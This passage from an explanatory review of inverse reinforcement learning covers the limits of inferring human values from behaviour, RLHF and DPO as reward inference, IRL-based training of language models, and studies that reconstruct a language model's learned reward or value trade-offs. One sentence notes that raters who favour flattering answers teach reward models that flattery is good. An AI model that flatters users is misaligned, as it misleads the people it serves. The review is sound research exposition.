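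The argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment. De Font-Reaulx also suggests that an IRL program would wrongly infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. This would happen if the program's model left out flu. A model that included flu could treat vaccination as a means to an end, just as the models in earlier sections treat studying. But a liking for vaccinations would explain her choice equally well, so the program would still need the kinds of extra evidence that distinguish the original student from the rival. It would also need information about what Miriam believes about the risk.

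### Whether unlimited data would be enough

Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) considers an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano argues that nobody knows how to use this table to work out even roughly what the person wants. The table makes it trivial to predict the person's actions, but a machine that only copies those actions will repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, it needs information about which actions are mistakes, which the table doesn't contain.

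The present-biased student studies on 52% of evenings. A complete table of how often the student studies would include this figure and the figure for every other course and every possible payment, but it would not show whether any evening of rest was a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is a formal version of this point.

Letting Russell's machine ask questions helps when data are scarce. But Christiano's table already contains the person's answer to every question, and the machine would still need a theory of when people's answers are reliable. Narrow value learning is a better reply to the objection. A program that helps someone fix a bug can assume the person is roughly competent and has sensible goals, and the person can quickly correct its mistakes. The objection is much stronger against a machine that is supposed to work out better than people can what is good for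 them over a lifetime.

### Why long plans make errors worse

Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt raise a related problem in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). To infer someone's long-term goals, an observer would ideally follow that person for months or years. But companies mostly have short records of many different people, such as their visits to one website.

Long plans also magnify mistakes in the behavioural model. Suppose a person's true discount factor is 0.98 per day and the observer assumes 0.99. The observer will underestimate a reward that arrives tomorrow by about 1%. For a reward 100 days away, the true weight is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 and the assumed weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the estimate will be only 36% of the true value. Because the most important things in people's lives tend to be distant, IRL is least reliable at estimating the values an ambitious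 system would most need to learn.

Better models of planning would reduce these errors. An observer can also avoid some of them by asking people directly which outcomes they prefer, instead of, for example, inferring the value of a degree from years of homework. However, people may be poor at imagining outcomes that far away, which would make their answers inaccurate too.

### Whether preferences represent values at all

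*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of values such as kindness or fairness, which people use as reasons when forming their preferences. A reward function records that someone prefers one outcome to another, but not why.

Using a single reward function also assumes that people can compare everything they value on one scale, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. Suppose a student is torn between a career in music and staying home to care for a parent. If half of the people in this position choose each option, a softmax model would assign the two options equal rewards and predict that a bonus worth 1 unit for choosing music would raise its share to 73%. But someone who can't compare the two might be just as torn after being offered the bonus.

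Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. The standards would limit what an assistant may do for a user, but the assistant would still have to work out what the user wants within those limits. IRL can help with that narrower task, but it cannot supply the standards, because how people behave doesn't determine how an assistant ought to treat them.

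### What comparisons add to demonstrations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, mostly uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two responses to the same request and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score, using the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

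A person's comparison of two answers is modelled as a softmax choice between two options. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain that comparisons take less effort to collect than demonstrations, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparisons can also train a system to do better than any demonstrator, since people can recognise a better answer than they could write.

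An interviewer can also learn things that behaviour can't reveal, by asking people to compare options they never choose between in practice. The table shows how often the original and rival students would choose the first option in each pair.

| Comparison | Original student | Rival student |
|---|---|---|
| An evening of study or an evening of rest, judged only as an evening | 27% | 97% |
| An evening of music or an evening of rest, judged only as an evening | 62% | 50% |
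| An evening of study or an evening of rest, judged with all its consequences | 64% | 64% |

Only the first two questions tell the students apart. The third asks for the same judgement the students make every evening, so it has the same ambiguity. Comparing complete futures that start from the same state doesn't help either, because potential shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount. So the interviewer has to make sure people answer the question as intended.

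In RLHF, comparisons reveal only differences in value between responses to the same request. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one request wouldn't change any predicted choice, so the scores can't show whether a good poem is worth more than a good medical answer. Raters' mistakes are also a problem, as demonstrators' are. A rater who prefers flattering answers gives the reward model evidence that flattery is good, and a rater who sees only the answer can't judge how well it will serve someone a year later.

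### Learning several values and their weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first use comparisons between options to learn what each named value, such as comfort or sustainability, means in practice. They then use maximum entropy IRL to infer from a person's behaviour how much weight that person gives each value. They chose comparisons for the first step because someone who always takes the best option reveals nothing about how the other options compare with each other.

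One test used a simulated fire with 1,200 states, in which firefighters weigh professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The method first learned the two values from 10,000 comparisons. It then recovered each firefighter's weights to within about 0.002 and correctly predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random courses of action.

The other test simulated drivers who weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency when choosing routes on 714 road segments based on a map of Shanghai. The inferred weights reproduced every driver's route, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. A driver with true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 received estimates of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also save fuel in this simulation, so a driver who cares only about speed and comfort can look like one who also cares about the environment. The mistake would matter if a new road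 were fast but used a lot of fuel.

These tests are easier than real life. The comparisons included exact measures of how much better one option was, and the simulated people chose according to the model. IRL was also given their exact policies instead of a sample of their choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on what each value means and that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the values. Naming the values partly addresses Zhi-Xuan's complaint that rewards leave out people's reasons, but adding them up still assumes people can trade any value against any other.

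### The role of IRL in training language models

Text generation by a language model fits the MDP framework, except that the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word), and together they determine the next state. Developers begin by training the model to imitate written text and example answers. Sun and van der Schaar point out that errors can accumulate with this training, because each mistake takes the model further from the texts it learned from. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the text's length.

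RLHF then trains the language model to produce responses that score well on the reward model, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. Like Hotz and Miller's method, it infers differences in value from differences in log-probability. It adjusts the language model's probabilities until their changes from the starting values fit the raters' choices. Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as IRL because both infer an objective from human judgements, and by that broad definition developers already use IRL routinely to make chatbots.

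IRL from demonstrations alone has a much smaller role. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) credit recent advances in reasoning to checkable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right, so nobody has to infer the reward. But many tasks have no such check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that many of these tasks have plenty of good expert answers, and uses IRL to train a model on them. Bou and colleagues report that this method was still less accurate than training with checkable rewards.

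Their own method closed this gap on three tasks. It works like GAIL, with one language model writing answers and a second, the judge, acting as the discriminator. The method did as well at multiplying four-digit numbers as training with a program that checked the answers. With a large judge, it did better than the checkable reward after 4,000 training steps on a puzzle that involves writing arithmetic expressions in code. It also learned to write abstracts for grant proposals that scientists found harder to tell from real ones than abstracts written by leading language models.

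This makes IRL a promising way to train models on tasks where good examples exist but nobody can write a test for good answers. As with GAIL, however, the developer doesn't end up with a lasting description of what makes an answer good. An abstract may also pass for a real one even if it describes a bad research project.

### Reading a language model's reward from its outputs

IRL can also be used on language models, to find out what their training has rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write fewer toxic sentences. They then tried to reconstruct the reward by looking for a score that ranked non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic ones from the original, with a double penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

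The reconstructed rewards correctly classified 84.2% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used these rewards to retrain the original models. The table shows how likely each model was to produce toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF with the true reward | After RLHF with the reconstructed reward |
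|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the reconstructed reward worked about as well as the true one. The result for the larger model is less informative because even the true reward had little effect. The researchers also knew they were looking for toxicity and sorted the examples accordingly, so the experiment doesn't show that IRL could discover a goal nobody suspected.

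The inferred reward was ambiguous here too, as is usual. The procedure saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of these functions performed similarly well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because it offers several plausible accounts of what people want, but it is a limitation for an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer used.

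An observer can narrow down which rewards might explain a choice by starting from a theory of how people make the same choice. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a psychological model of polite speech. In one example, a speaker gives someone their opinion of a cake that deserves one star out of five, choosing among eight phrases such as "not amazing". The model assumes softmax choice and gives separate weights to being informative, being kind and appearing to care about both. Murthy and colleagues inferred these weights from the phrases that language models chose.

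Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information and less to kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the models' weights in the expected direction, but further than they moved people's. The researchers also followed eight versions of two open models through training, and the weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. These weights are easier to interpret than a neural network's scores, but they describe only the trade-offs that the psychological model includes, so a language model that chose its phrases for some other reason would still receive a weight for kindness.
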